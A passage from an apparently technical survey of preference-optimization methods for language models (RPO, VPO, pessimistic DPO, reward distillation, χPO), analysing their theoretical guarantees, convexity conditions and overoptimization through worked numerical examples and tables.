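Liu and colleagues also extend the guarantee to prompts from a different source than the training prompts. If no prompt is more than K times as common in the new source as in the training source, the bound on the loss relative to the best policy grows by at most a factor of K. They argue that this condition roughly holds for two public benchmarks because the benchmark prompts overlap with the training prompts in a plot of the two main principal components of their embeddings. This is weak evidence because the embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, and prompts that overlap in two components can be far apart in the others.

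### When the order can be reversed

RPO inherits this guarantee only if swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the solution unchanged. In general, the swap can change the solution, because a policy chosen for one reward function can do better on that function than a policy that must perform well on all of them.

In the four-response example, the two reward functions differ only in which rare response is worth 1. With β = 0.1 and the KL penalty subtracted from the reward, a policy chosen first and then scored under the worse of the two functions can achieve at most 0.45. If the reward function is chosen first, the best policy for it achieves 0.71, whichever function it is, but that policy earns a true reward of only 0.03 if the other function is correct.

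Theorem 5.6 of Liu and colleagues gives conditions under which the order makes no difference. The class of reward functions must be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and contains its own limits. The objective must also be "convex-like", meaning that for any two reward functions r₁ and r₂ in the class, and any weight α between 0 and 1, the class contains some r₃ for which the objective is at most α times its value at r₁ plus (1 − α) times its value at r₂. The same r₃ must work for every policy.

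A convex class, which contains every weighted average of any two of its members, meets the second condition. The policy's average reward is linear in r and the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in r, so a weighted average of r₁ and r₂ can serve as r₃. Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem then implies that the two values are equal. The KL penalty ensures that each reward function has exactly one best policy, and Liu and colleagues use this to show that the two orders produce the same policy as well as the same value.

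They name two kinds of convex class. One contains rewards that are linear in fixed features, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues. The other contains all functions that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the reward can change as the prompt and response change. The Lipschitz class sounds closer to what a large neural network can represent, but it is so large that the stated bound gets worse with more data. The bound contains the logarithm of M, the number of functions needed to approximate the class, and the theorem requires a finer approximation as n grows. For Lipschitz functions of two or more variables, log M grows at least as fast as n². A linear class with a moderate number of features doesn't have this problem.

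### A case where the supervised term changes nothing

Huang and colleagues show what can go wrong when the class is not convex. Suppose the class contains only the two reward functions from the four-response example. If neither rare response appears in the dataset, the two functions have the same DPO loss.

The supervised term can't distinguish them either. If the baseline consists of chosen responses, it includes only the covered and worthless ones, and the best policies for the two reward functions give these the same probabilities. If the baseline is the reference model, the supervised term also includes the rare responses. Each policy makes one of them very likely and the other very unlikely, but the reference model gives both the same weight, so the term has the same value for both policies. The two policies' RPO losses are therefore equal for every η, and the minimizer may be the policy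 for the wrong function.

The result is very different if the class also contains the weighted averages of the two functions. All of these averages fit the data equally well, so they have the same plain DPO loss and differ only in the supervised term. An equal average gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, which minimizes Z_r and leaves the most probability for the baseline. It therefore minimizes the RPO loss for any positive η. The table shows both outcomes for n = 10 and β = 0.1.

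| Response | True reward | Reference model | RPO, two reward functions, wrong one selected | RPO, averages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.830 |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.083 |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 0.05 | 0.937 | 0.083 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The last column is also the max-min policy for the original class of two. The pessimistic objective therefore works well in this example even without convexity, since its policy earns about as much as always giving the covered response. The failure comes entirely from reversing the order of the max and the min.

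Huang and colleagues' formal result, Proposition A.1, needs one more prompt to cover large values of β. On the second prompt, the covered response is better than all the others by a small margin, (log 2)/(2 log n), and the two reward functions agree about this. They compare RPO with a policy that always gives the covered response, which is at most twice as likely under that policy as under the reference model. With probability at least 6%, the following holds for every weight on the supervised term:

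- If β is at most 1/(2 log n), RPO loses at least 1/16 in average reward, however large n is. The loss comes from the four-response prompt, where the policy moves too much probability to the bad response.
- If β is at least 1/(2 log n), RPO loses at least about 0.043/log n. The penalty is now strong enough to matter on the second prompt, where it keeps at least a third of the probability on responses that are known to be worse.

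Neither loss shrinks fast enough for a single-policy guarantee, so RPO has no such guarantee for arbitrary reward classes. Huang and colleagues show that χPO achieves the 1/√n rate on this problem.

They found the failure surprising because an online method by Xie and colleagues (2024) flips the sign of the supervised term and needs no convexity. That method needs none because the flipped term encourages optimism. An optimistic learner maximizes over both policies and reward functions, and the order of two maximizations can always be swapped without changing the result. A pessimistic learner combines a maximization with a minimization, so swapping the order is generally not valid.

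### Does the objection apply to language models?

The proof assumes that ties go to the wrong reward function. Breaking ties with a fair coin would only halve the chance of failure. The tie can also be removed by having the wrong function value the bad response at 0.99 instead of 1. The RPO loss would then be strictly lower for the wrong function at any positive η, because the supervised term favours the function that predicts slightly less reward, even though both predict far too much. The resulting policy would still give the bad response 93% of the time.

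The class of two reward functions is a more serious limitation. A real training run starts from the reference model, so that model is always an available policy, but Huang and colleagues' class leaves it out. Adding it to the four-response example helps if the supervised term is strong enough. At β = 0.1, staying at the reference model has a lower expected loss than switching to the wrong policy once η exceeds about 0.04. The average true reward is then 0.30 instead of 0.03, although it still cannot reach 0.50. At the η of 0.005 that Liu and colleagues used, the wrong policy would still have the lower expected loss. The same would be true in the limit of their theorem if β stayed below Huang and colleagues' threshold, because the theorem's η shrinks as the dataset grows while the wrong policy's average advantage in fit does not.

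For large β, the loss guaranteed by the proposition is also small in absolute terms. With a million comparisons, the bound of 0.043/log n is about 0.003 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Developers would hardly notice a loss of that size, but it matters for the theory because it rules out the 1/√n rate.

The answer depends mostly on whether the class of reward functions that a language model can express is close enough to convex. Huang and colleagues call the convexity condition unrealistic for language models and give neural networks as an example of a class that can violate it, but they don't measure the size of the violation. The supervised term can still work when the class isn't convex, because convexity is sufficient for the reversal but not necessary.

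In DPO-like methods, the average of two policies' implicit rewards corresponds to a policy proportional to √(π₁ · π₂). So if the class of implicit rewards is convex, the policy class must contain this blend whenever it contains π₁ and π₂.

In one simple case, the model can represent a blend of any two of its policies, meaning a policy whose implicit reward is the average of theirs. If every response is a single token and training changes only the model's last layer, each token's score is linear in the trainable weights, so averaging the weights of two models averages their implicit rewards, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. This argument fails for longer responses, because a language model normalizes its probabilities at every token, while the blend requires normalizing once over all complete responses, and the two procedures usually give different policies. It also fails when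 training changes earlier layers, because the scores are then no longer linear in the weights. A large network might still approximate most blends well, and the proposition doesn't rule that out.

The reasoning behind Theorem 5.6 also indicates how good the approximation would have to be. If reversing the order raises the value of the objective by g, the KL divergence of the max-min policy from the RPO policy is at most g/(ηβ). In the four-response example with two reward functions, g is 0.26η, so the bound is 2.6, which is exactly the distance between the last two columns of the table. Under the theorem's settings, η and β both shrink like 1/√n, so ηβ shrinks like 1/n. The bound therefore guarantees that RPO approaches the max-min policy only if g shrinks faster than 1/n. A fixed departure from convexity that seems negligible with a small dataset could matter with a large one, although g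 might also shrink as more comparisons rule out competing reward functions.

More data would also help if it included comparisons with the rare responses. The failure requires two reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well but disagree about a response the policy could move to, and these comparisons would distinguish between them. In the four-response example, the rare responses become rarer as n grows, so a larger dataset is never enough to cover them. If the reference model stayed fixed as the dataset grew, both rare responses would eventually appear, but a language model has so many possible responses that some will always be missing.

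In the latest version of the RPO paper, posted in December 2024, Liu and colleagues state the convexity condition but don't cite Huang and colleagues or consider what happens when the condition fails. Their guarantee for the max-min policy holds either way because it doesn't require convexity. For the loss that developers can minimize in practice, the guarantee covers linear rewards and other convex classes of moderate size. Neither paper settles whether it extends to a full language model. Both analyses also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which gradient descent on a neural network may not do.

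Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) reaches almost the same loss from a different starting point, and its own guarantee assumes linear rewards.

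## What does value-incentivized preference optimization do?

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) deliberately biases the reward function that DPO fits implicitly. It biases the reward downwards when the dataset is fixed and upwards when developers can collect new comparisons during training. For fixed data, this gives the same loss as RPO, but through a different derivation that extends to online training with one change of sign.

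### Biasing the fitted reward

Maximum likelihood picks the reward function that best explains the comparisons and ignores what a policy trained on that reward would do. VPO adds a second criterion. Let

J*(r) = max over π of { E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

be the optimal value of r, meaning the best regularized score that any policy could get if r were the true reward. For fixed data, VPO picks the reward function that minimizes

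ℓ(r) + α · J*(r),

where ℓ(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the n comparisons and α sets the strength of the bias. If several reward functions fit about equally well, this favours the one under which a policy has the least to gain. Online VPO subtracts the second term instead, which favours the reward function with the most to gain.

This approach, reward-biased maximum likelihood, goes back to Kumar and Becker (1982), and earlier work in reinforcement learning used it for optimistic exploration. It is attractive for language models because it doesn't require computing a margin of error, which is impractical for a large neural network.

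VPO needs a baseline for the same reason as RPO: comparisons reveal rewards only up to a shift for each prompt, so lowering every reward equally would reduce J*(r) without changing the fit. Cen and colleagues supply the baseline with a calibration policy, π_cal, which they fix in advance. They allow only reward functions that satisfy

E_cal[ r(x, y) ] = 0,

where the average runs over prompts and over responses from π_cal. Any reward function can meet this condition after a suitable shift, so the condition rules out no pattern of preferences. J*(r) then measures how far the best policy would beat π_cal under r, minus the KL penalty.

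### From the biased reward to a loss

The best policy for r, π_r, satisfies r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). So the quantity r − β log(π_r/π_ref) equals β log Z(x), whichever response it is evaluated on. J*(r) is the average of this quantity over responses from π_r, but responses from π_cal give the same average:

J*(r) = E_cal[ r − β log(π_r/π_ref) ] = −β · E_cal[ log(π_r/π_ref) ].

The second step uses the calibration condition. The reward has now dropped out, and the usual substitution turns ℓ(r) into n times the average DPO loss. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on π, the offline objective is

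n · L_DPO − αβ · E_cal[ log π(y|x) ].

Dividing the offline VPO loss by n gives the RPO loss with η = α/n and π_cal as the baseline. Offline VPO is therefore DPO plus a term that moves the policy towards the calibration policy, while the added term in online VPO moves the policy away from it.

If π_cal is the distribution of chosen responses, the extra term is the supervised loss that Liu and colleagues used in their experiments. Cen and colleagues call this choice heuristic and compare it to DPO-Positive, a DPO variant from Pal and colleagues (2024) meant to stop preferred answers from becoming less likely. If π_cal is the reference model, J*(r) equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), which has the policies in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. This divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so it is large when the trained policy gives very low probability to responses that the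 reference model often produces.

In the three-response example, VPO gives the same answers as RPO with the matching baseline.

The four-response example shows how the bias affects the choice of reward function. The table gives the optimal value of three candidates at β = 0.1, calibrated to the reference model. The third is the average of the other two. If neither rare response appears in the dataset, all three fit the comparisons equally well.

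| Reward function | Covered | First rare | Second rare | Worthless | Calibrated J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rare response is best | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Second rare response is best | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Equal average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

The table shows rewards before calibration, which subtracts 0.30 from each. Offline VPO, like RPO, selects the average for any positive α, while online VPO selects one of the first two. If the class contains only those two, Huang and colleagues' objection to RPO applies unchanged to offline VPO.

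### The guarantee for fixed data

Cen and colleagues show that the fitted reward and the learned policy form a saddle point of ℓ(r) + α · J(r, π), where J(r, π) is the regularized score of π under r. The reward minimizes this objective with the policy fixed, and the policy maximizes it with the reward fixed. The learned policy therefore maximizes the worst-case value of J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α over reward functions, where the second term penalizes reward functions that fit the data badly. Liu and colleagues found the same link to pessimism, and both results require the class of reward functions to be convex.

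Their Theorem 2 covers linear rewards. Each prompt and response has a vector φ of d known features with length at most 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The true and fitted weight vectors have length at most C. With α = √n and probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's regularized score falls short of that of the best policy, π*, by at most a constant times

( C₁ · ‖E_π*[φ]‖ + C₂ ) / √n,

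where

C₁ = e^C · ( √(d + log(1/δ)) + κ_D ) + C,

C₂ = e^C · κ_D² + C · κ_D + 1.

The norm ‖v‖ is the square root of vᵀ(Σ_D + I/n)⁻¹v, where Σ_D, the covariance matrix of the data, is the average outer product of φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) with itself. Vectors of the same length have a larger norm in directions where the compared responses rarely differed. A unit vector in a direction where they never differed has a norm of √n.

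The factor ‖E_π*[φ]‖ depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, as a single-policy guarantee requires. The difficulty is in κ_D, which is

κ_D = ‖E_π̂[φ] − E_cal[φ]‖.

The bound depends on the learned policy π̂, so it is useful only if the data also cover the policy that training produces. Cen and colleagues show that κ_D is at most 4/(s + 1/n), where s is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D. If s stays well above zero, κ_D is bounded and the 1/√n rate holds. This requires the compared responses to differ in every feature direction, which amounts to covering all policies. If s is zero, the limit on κ_D is 4n and the bound on the loss grows with more data. A more careful calculation reduces 4n to 2√n, which is still too large to give the 1/√n rate.

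So Theorem 2 as stated is not a single-policy guarantee. The weakness seems to lie in the proof rather than in the loss. The proof treats VPO as a perturbation of maximum likelihood and limits how far the bias can move the fitted weights, and this distance grows with κ_D. At an unconstrained minimum of the loss, however, the gradient is zero, which means that

E_π̂[φ] − E_cal[φ] = (1/α) · Σ wᵢ · ( φ(yᵢ⁺) − φ(yᵢ⁻) ),

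where wᵢ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that DPO gives to comparison i. The learned policy's average features can therefore differ from those of π_cal only in directions in which some compared pair differed. The directions that make s zero contribute nothing to κ_D.

Suppose each response in the four-response example has its own weight, and all ten comparisons are between the covered response and the worthless one, with the covered response winning six. At β = 0.1 and α = √10, VPO calibrated to the reference model leaves the probability of each rare response at exactly 0.05 and raises that of the covered response from 0.50 to 0.72. The average true reward rises from 0.30 to 0.41. κ_D is 0.22, while its stated limit is 40.

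This doesn't prove that κ_D is always small. Liu and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem because its coverage coefficient involves only the comparison policy. Linear rewards with bounded weights form a convex class, and the two losses coincide when π_cal is the baseline. The theorem's single-policy guarantee therefore extends to offline VPO with linear rewards if α grows like √n and β shrinks like 1/√n. For a class of neural networks, neither theorem applies to the loss that developers minimize.

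### Why online training reverses the sign

Overestimating rewards does less damage when developers can collect new comparisons. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for optimism. If the optimistic view is correct, the policy earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the resulting feedback helps to correct it. With a fixed dataset, this correction is lost because no rater sees the responses that would expose the error.

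In the four-response example, an optimistic learner might guess that the first rare response is best and produce it 94% of the time. If the guess is right, the learner has found the best response. Otherwise, raters will tend to prefer the covered response, and after enough comparisons the fit will switch to the second rare response. A pessimistic learner might never find out which rare response is good, particularly if both are much rarer than 1 in 20.

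In each round of online VPO, the developer samples two responses to a new prompt from the current policy, has a rater compare them, and refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. Cen and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows like √T for linear rewards. But their bound contains the factor exp(2C + C/β). When C is 1, this factor is about 20 for β = 1 and about 163,000 for β = 0.1.

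XPO, a method from Xie and colleagues, avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. It uses the same reversed term, calibrated to the reference model, but compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference model. This pairing matters because VPO's proof depends on how the current policy's responses compare with those of π_cal, while its data compare the current policy's responses with one another. Converting between the two introduces the exponential factor. In the example above, two draws from the optimistic policy are the same response 88% of the time, and comparing identical responses provides no information. If one draw comes from the reference model instead, the two match only 8% of the time.

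XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which is the largest ratio between the probability any candidate policy gives a response and the probability a single sampling distribution gives it, with that distribution chosen to make the largest ratio as small as possible. The distribution doesn't have to be the reference model, so with four responses coverability is at most 4, however rare the good response is under the reference model. For a language model, the corresponding bound is the number of possible texts, so the guarantee is useful only if the candidate policies overlap enough to make coverability much smaller. The theorem doesn't require linear rewards, but it assumes that the policy class contains the best regularized policy and that log-probability ratios are bounded.

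Xie and colleagues also show that, without deliberate exploration, online DPO can remain at least 1/8 below the best regularized score for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds in a problem with just two responses. This happens because the reference model almost never produces the better response. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same loss in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Their method, SELM, subtracts the reference model's average reward inside the optimistic term, which has the same effect as calibrating to the reference model. In practice, they split a preference dataset into three parts, train on one part per round with newly generated responses added, and use each round's model as the reference for the next.

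*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) disputes that these methods are optimistic. It proves that adding J*(r) as a bonus to the reward fit has no effect on the resulting policies under a KL penalty. But the lemma leaves out calibration, and without calibration a shift in the reward can absorb the whole bonus. With calibration to the reference model, the bonus becomes −β · E_ref[log π] plus a constant. This meets the paper's own definition of optimism, because it pushes down harder on responses that the reference model produces more often. The result is better read as a proof that calibration is essential, and the same reasoning holds for the pessimistic sign.

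Wu and colleagues pose a more basic challenge by obtaining a total shortfall of order log T online, without optimism or pessimism, when the KL penalty is part of the goal. A bound of order log T can still include a factor exponential in 1/β, as their offline guarantee does, so the result is compatible with the failure of online DPO, and exploration matters most when β is small.

### A worst case over chosen reward models

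VPO never lists the reward functions it guards against. Fisch and colleagues do list them, in a method that brings back the separate reward models that DPO had removed. In its simplest form, called reward model distillation, developers fit one reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy so that its implicit reward reproduces the model's score differences. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

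( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β log( π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) + β log( π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) ) )².

The pairs need no human labels, because the reward model scores them. If the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimizes the loss is the best KL-regularized policy for r. Because the scores are finite, the loss never pushes the gap between chosen and rejected responses toward infinity, as DPO can.

A single reward model can still be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a family S of reward models and look for the policy that maximizes

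min over r in S of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] } − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Subtracting the reference model's average reward serves as calibration. For each r in S, the highest achievable score is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), the same expression as in VPO. Their Theorem 2 states that the solution is the policy π_r, among r in S, with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

The proof exchanges the maximum and the minimum, which is a problem because S is a finite list and so isn't convex. In the four-response example, let S contain the two original reward functions. By the theorem, the solution would be the policy that is optimal for one of them. At β = 0.1, that policy's worst-case score is −0.53, compared with 0 for the reference model and 0.15 for the best policy for the average of the two functions. The theorem holds if S also contains all weighted averages of its members.

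In training, Fisch and colleagues use a less strict loss, which adds γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the distillation loss for whichever member of S the policy matches best. They show that this implicitly enlarges S to include every reward function whose score differences on the training pairs are close enough to some member's. If those pairs leave out both rare responses, the average of the two functions has the same score differences on the pairs as each function does, so it belongs to the enlarged S. If the pairs include the rare responses, a small γ can still leave the policy close to one member's optimum.

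Fisch and colleagues also apply the same penalty directly to DPO, with no separate reward model. This version, called pessimistic DPO, has the same loss as offline VPO calibrated to the reference model, with γ = ηβ. The implicit family then consists of all reward functions whose DPO loss is close to the minimum.

At least one member of an explicit family of rewards has to approximate the true reward well, since we can learn little about the true reward from the worst case over wrong ones. The members also have to differ where the data might be misleading. In one experiment, Fisch and colleagues controlled how often the longer response won in the training data, to simulate a misleading link between length and quality. They then trained five reward models on subsets where the longer response's win rate ranged from 20% to 80%. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model brought no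 gains.

A family that is too large also causes problems, because some member will penalize every departure from the reference model. Adding a third function to the four-response example is enough to cause this. If that function gives the worthless response 0.5 and the others 0, no policy can improve on the reference model under all three functions, so the pessimistic solution is to change nothing. When the covered response wins six comparisons out of ten, the data are only about 2.7 times as likely under the true reward function as under the third one.

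## How does the chi-squared penalty change DPO?

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes one function in the DPO loss, replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. Huang and colleagues derived this from a penalty that grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient C^π, whereas the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of C^π. The derivation doesn't involve a worst-case reward function, so there is no maximum and minimum to swap, and χPO doesn't need the convexity condition that RPO and offline VPO rely on.

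### From the penalty to the loss

The chi-squared divergence between a policy and the reference model is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[ (π/π_ref − 1)² ].

When the square is expanded and averaged under the reference model, the (π/π_ref)² term averages to C^π, π/π_ref averages to 1, and the constant is 1, so the divergence equals (C^π − 1)/2. For a policy that always gives one response, the divergence is 9.5 if the reference model gives that response with probability 0.05, and about 500,000 if the probability is one in a million.

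The obvious plan is to put this penalty in place of the KL penalty and repeat the DPO derivation. It fails at the step that recovers the reward from its own best policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{ 0, (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β },

where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Every response with a reward below λ(x) gets a probability of exactly zero. In the four-response example with the wrong fit and β = 0.1, λ is 0.36, so the worthless response gets zero. It would also get zero if its fitted reward were 0.3 instead of 0, and the rest of the policy would be the same. The policy therefore doesn't determine the reward, and DPO's substitution has nothing to work with.

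Huang and colleagues fix this by keeping a KL penalty as well. The objective becomes

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

With z = π/π_ref, the two divergences together are the average of f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z under the reference model. The derivative of f is

φ(z) = z + log z.

Moving a little probability onto a response gains r and costs βφ(z). At the best policy, the gain minus the cost must be the same for every response to a prompt, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. This means that

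r(x, y) = β · φ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + Z(x)

for some Z(x) that doesn't depend on the response. The logarithm in φ goes to minus infinity as z goes to zero, so the best policy never drops a response completely, and each policy corresponds to one reward function up to a shift. As in DPO, Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves

L_χPO = −log σ( clip[ β φ( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β φ( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

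Here clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. The KL penalty is needed only to make the substitution possible, so its weight just has to be positive. With φ(z) = z + γ log z, the guarantee is almost the same for any γ between 0 and 1.

### How far the policy can move

The mixed penalty lowers the upper bound on π/π_ref for the best policy from exp(R/β) to 1 + R/β. The ratios π/π_ref average to 1 under the reference model, so at least one response has a ratio of at most 1, and its φ is also at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so φ differs by at most R/β between responses, and no response has a φ above 1 + R/β. For ratios above 1, φ(z) is larger than z, so the ratio is also below 1 + R/β.

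With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 instead of about 22,000. A one-in-a-million response can't become more common than 11 in a million, however high its fitted reward. This holds even if the response really is excellent, so χPO gives up on very rare good answers to protect against very rare bad ones.

This limit is less restrictive for language models than it sounds. Almost any complete text has a tiny probability, but the limit also applies to the combined probability of a group of responses. If good answers to a question make up 5% of the reference model's output, χPO at β = 0.1 could raise their share to as much as 55%.

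### The guarantee

Huang and colleagues' main result, Theorem 3.1, assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that both responses in each pair come from the reference model. It also assumes that the set of candidate policies, Π, contains the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. The implicit reward in χPO is βφ(π/π_ref), and the theorem assumes that, for every policy in Π, the implicit rewards of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V, where V is at least R.

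With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy then satisfies, for every comparison policy π* at once,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × [ V e^(2R) · √( C^π* · L/n ) + β · C^π* + V² e^(4R) · L/(βn) ],

where L = log(|Π|/δ) and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The first term is statistical error, which comes from estimating rewards from n comparisons. The second is bias, the reward that the penalty costs even when the fit is right. The third is overoptimization error, which increases as β gets smaller.

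The second and third terms balance when β is proportional to V e^(2R) · √( L/(n · C^π*) ). All three terms then shrink like √(C^π*/n), which is a single-policy guarantee. A developer doesn't know C^π* in advance, but leaving it out of the formula for β still gives a bound for every comparison policy. That bound grows with C^π* instead of its square root, so it is about 4.5 times larger for a policy with a coefficient of 20. When a class of bounded reward functions defines the candidate policies, some value of β achieves the better rate for all comparison policies at once, but Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from data.

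The theorem's constants are too large for it to predict anything about a real training run. Even with two candidate policies, V = R = 1, a coverage coefficient of 2 and δ = 0.05, the version of the bound with explicit constants falls below the largest possible loss only after about 1.9 million comparisons. The theorem is useful for its rate and because no other policy's coverage appears in the bound.

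χPO needs to know the probabilities of the policy that produced the data. PEPO, a later DPO-type method from Barla and colleagues, is designed for the case where the developer doesn't know them. It has a single-policy guarantee for any β, proved for a finite list of prompts and responses. Its bound is also exponential in the range of the rewards, which Barla and colleagues note is conjectured to be unavoidable with offline data.

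### Why the penalty cancels the error

The proof treats χPO as if it had fitted a reward model, namely the implicit reward r̂ = βφ(π̂/π_ref) of the trained policy. Minimizing the loss amounts to maximum likelihood over all the implicit rewards that the candidate policies can express. Standard results then say that r̂ is accurate on the kind of data it was fitted to. Let ε² be the mean squared error in the clipped reward difference between two responses from the reference model. With high probability,

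ε² ≤ 128 R² e^(4R) · L/n.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again carries this accuracy over to another policy π at a cost set by C^π. If one response comes from π and the other from the reference model, the average size of the error is at most

(2V/R) · √( C^π · ε² ).

The factor V/R comes from the clipping. True reward differences lie between −R and R, so an implicit difference that reaches the clipping limit of 2R is wrong by at least R. Such errors must be rare on the reference model's responses, or ε² would be large. When they do occur, the assumption on V limits the unclipped error.

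The link to pessimism is that the trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward r̂ under the mixed penalty. Shifting probability onto any response increases the expected reward at rate r̂ and the penalty at rate βφ(z). These rates are equal by definition, so no small shift improves the objective, and because the objective is concave in the policy, no large shift does either. This is true of any policy with nonzero probabilities, even a badly trained one. The optimizer therefore only has to fit the comparisons, because the parameterization already includes the penalty.

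Since π̂ is at least as good as π* on this penalized objective, the true loss J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most the sum of two parts. One is the amount by which the objective underrates π*, which is at most the error under π* plus the penalty on π*. Both depend only on C^π*. The other is the amount by which it overrates π̂. Apart from a small constant multiple of β, this is at most

(2V/R) · ε · √C^π̂ − β · C^π̂/2.

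The first term is the possible error in the fitted reward and the second is the penalty. The error grows with the square root of C^π̂, while the penalty grows linearly. The trained policy may have a very large C^π̂, which would make the bound useless without the penalty. Because the penalty grows faster, the error minus the penalty can't exceed 2V²ε²/(R²β) for any C^π̂, so the overoptimization term replaces C^π̂ in the result.

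A KL penalty can't do this, because the square root of C^π outgrows any multiple of its logarithm.

### The four-response example

In the four-response example, χPO and DPO fit the same comparisons, so both can select the wrong reward function, but χPO turns the wrong rewards into a different policy. The table compares the results at β = 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Reference model | DPO | Chi-squared penalty alone | χPO |
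|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.682 | 0.723 |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 0.05 | 0.937 | 0.318 | 0.259 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

χPO makes the bad response about five times as likely as before, while DPO makes it nearly 19 times as likely. The covered response gains probability under χPO, so the likelihood displacement that DPO shows here doesn't occur. The coverage coefficient of χPO's policy is 2.4, compared with 17.5 for DPO's.

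Comparing the methods at the same β favors χPO, because χPO applies two penalties with weight β and DPO applies only one. The next table shows the average true reward at several values of β, for both the wrong fit and the right one.

| β | DPO, wrong fit | χPO, wrong fit | DPO, right fit | χPO, right fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
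| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

With the wrong fit, χPO's best reward is about 0.37, near β = 0.15, which is only slightly above DPO's best of 0.34. Both are well below the 0.5 from always giving the covered response. χPO is much less sensitive than DPO to the choice of β, but it still does badly at β = 0.02, where it gives the bad response 97% of the time and gets a reward of only 0.02.

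χPO also gains less than DPO when the fit happens to be right. If a coin flip decided which reward function the fit selected, χPO at β = 0.1 would average 0.49 and DPO 0.50. The penalty narrows the spread between good and bad luck, which is what a worst-case guarantee asks for, without raising the average.

χPO's theoretical advantage appears with more data. In the version with 10,000 comparisons, DPO needs a β of about 0.11 to avoid the bad response, and at that β it can lose 0.03 on a prompt with two equally common responses. χPO can use β = 0.01, where it loses about 0.001 relative to the covered response on the four-response prompt and at most about 0.005 on the two-response prompt. As n grows, χPO can lower β like 1/√n, while DPO can lower it only like 1/log n.

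### The three-response example

χPO does less well in the three-response example. A rater has preferred a to b once, and nobody has compared either with c. If R = 1 and β = 0.1, the χPO loss reaches its minimum when the implicit reward of a is at least 2 points above that of b. A policy that almost never gives b, but gives a 1% of the time and c 99% of the time, meets this condition and earns an average true reward of 0.01. Like the DPO loss, the χPO loss alone does not determine the probability of c.

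The theorem avoids this because its assumption about V covers every pair of responses, including those that no rater saw. Suppose V = 1, so that no candidate policy's implicit rewards for two responses differ by more than one point. In the best fit, a's implicit reward is then exactly one point above b's. The implicit reward of c can't exceed a's, because it would then be more than one point above b's. So c's probability can't grow by a larger factor than a's, which caps π(c) at 0.18. The average true reward is at least 0.82, up from 0.675 for the reference model.

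The chi-squared penalty does not contribute to this improvement, because DPO with the same limit on its implicit rewards would have the same cap of 0.18. The penalty matters when the comparison is less lopsided. If raters compare a and b a million times, the fitted gap is half a point, and the limit lets the implicit reward of c rise up to half a point above that of a. In the worst case, DPO then gives c 97% of the time and earns 0.03, while χPO gives c 47% of the time and earns 0.52.

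That is still below the reference model's 0.675, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee doesn't extend to a dataset that leaves out c, which the reference model gives 10% of the time. If the reference model had written the responses, about one pair in five would have included c, and a million comparisons would have shown how bad c is.

### Gradients and long responses

Each χPO step moves the model's parameters in the direction

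w · [ (1 + z⁺) · ∇log π(y⁺|x) − (1 + z⁻) · ∇log π(y⁻|x) ],

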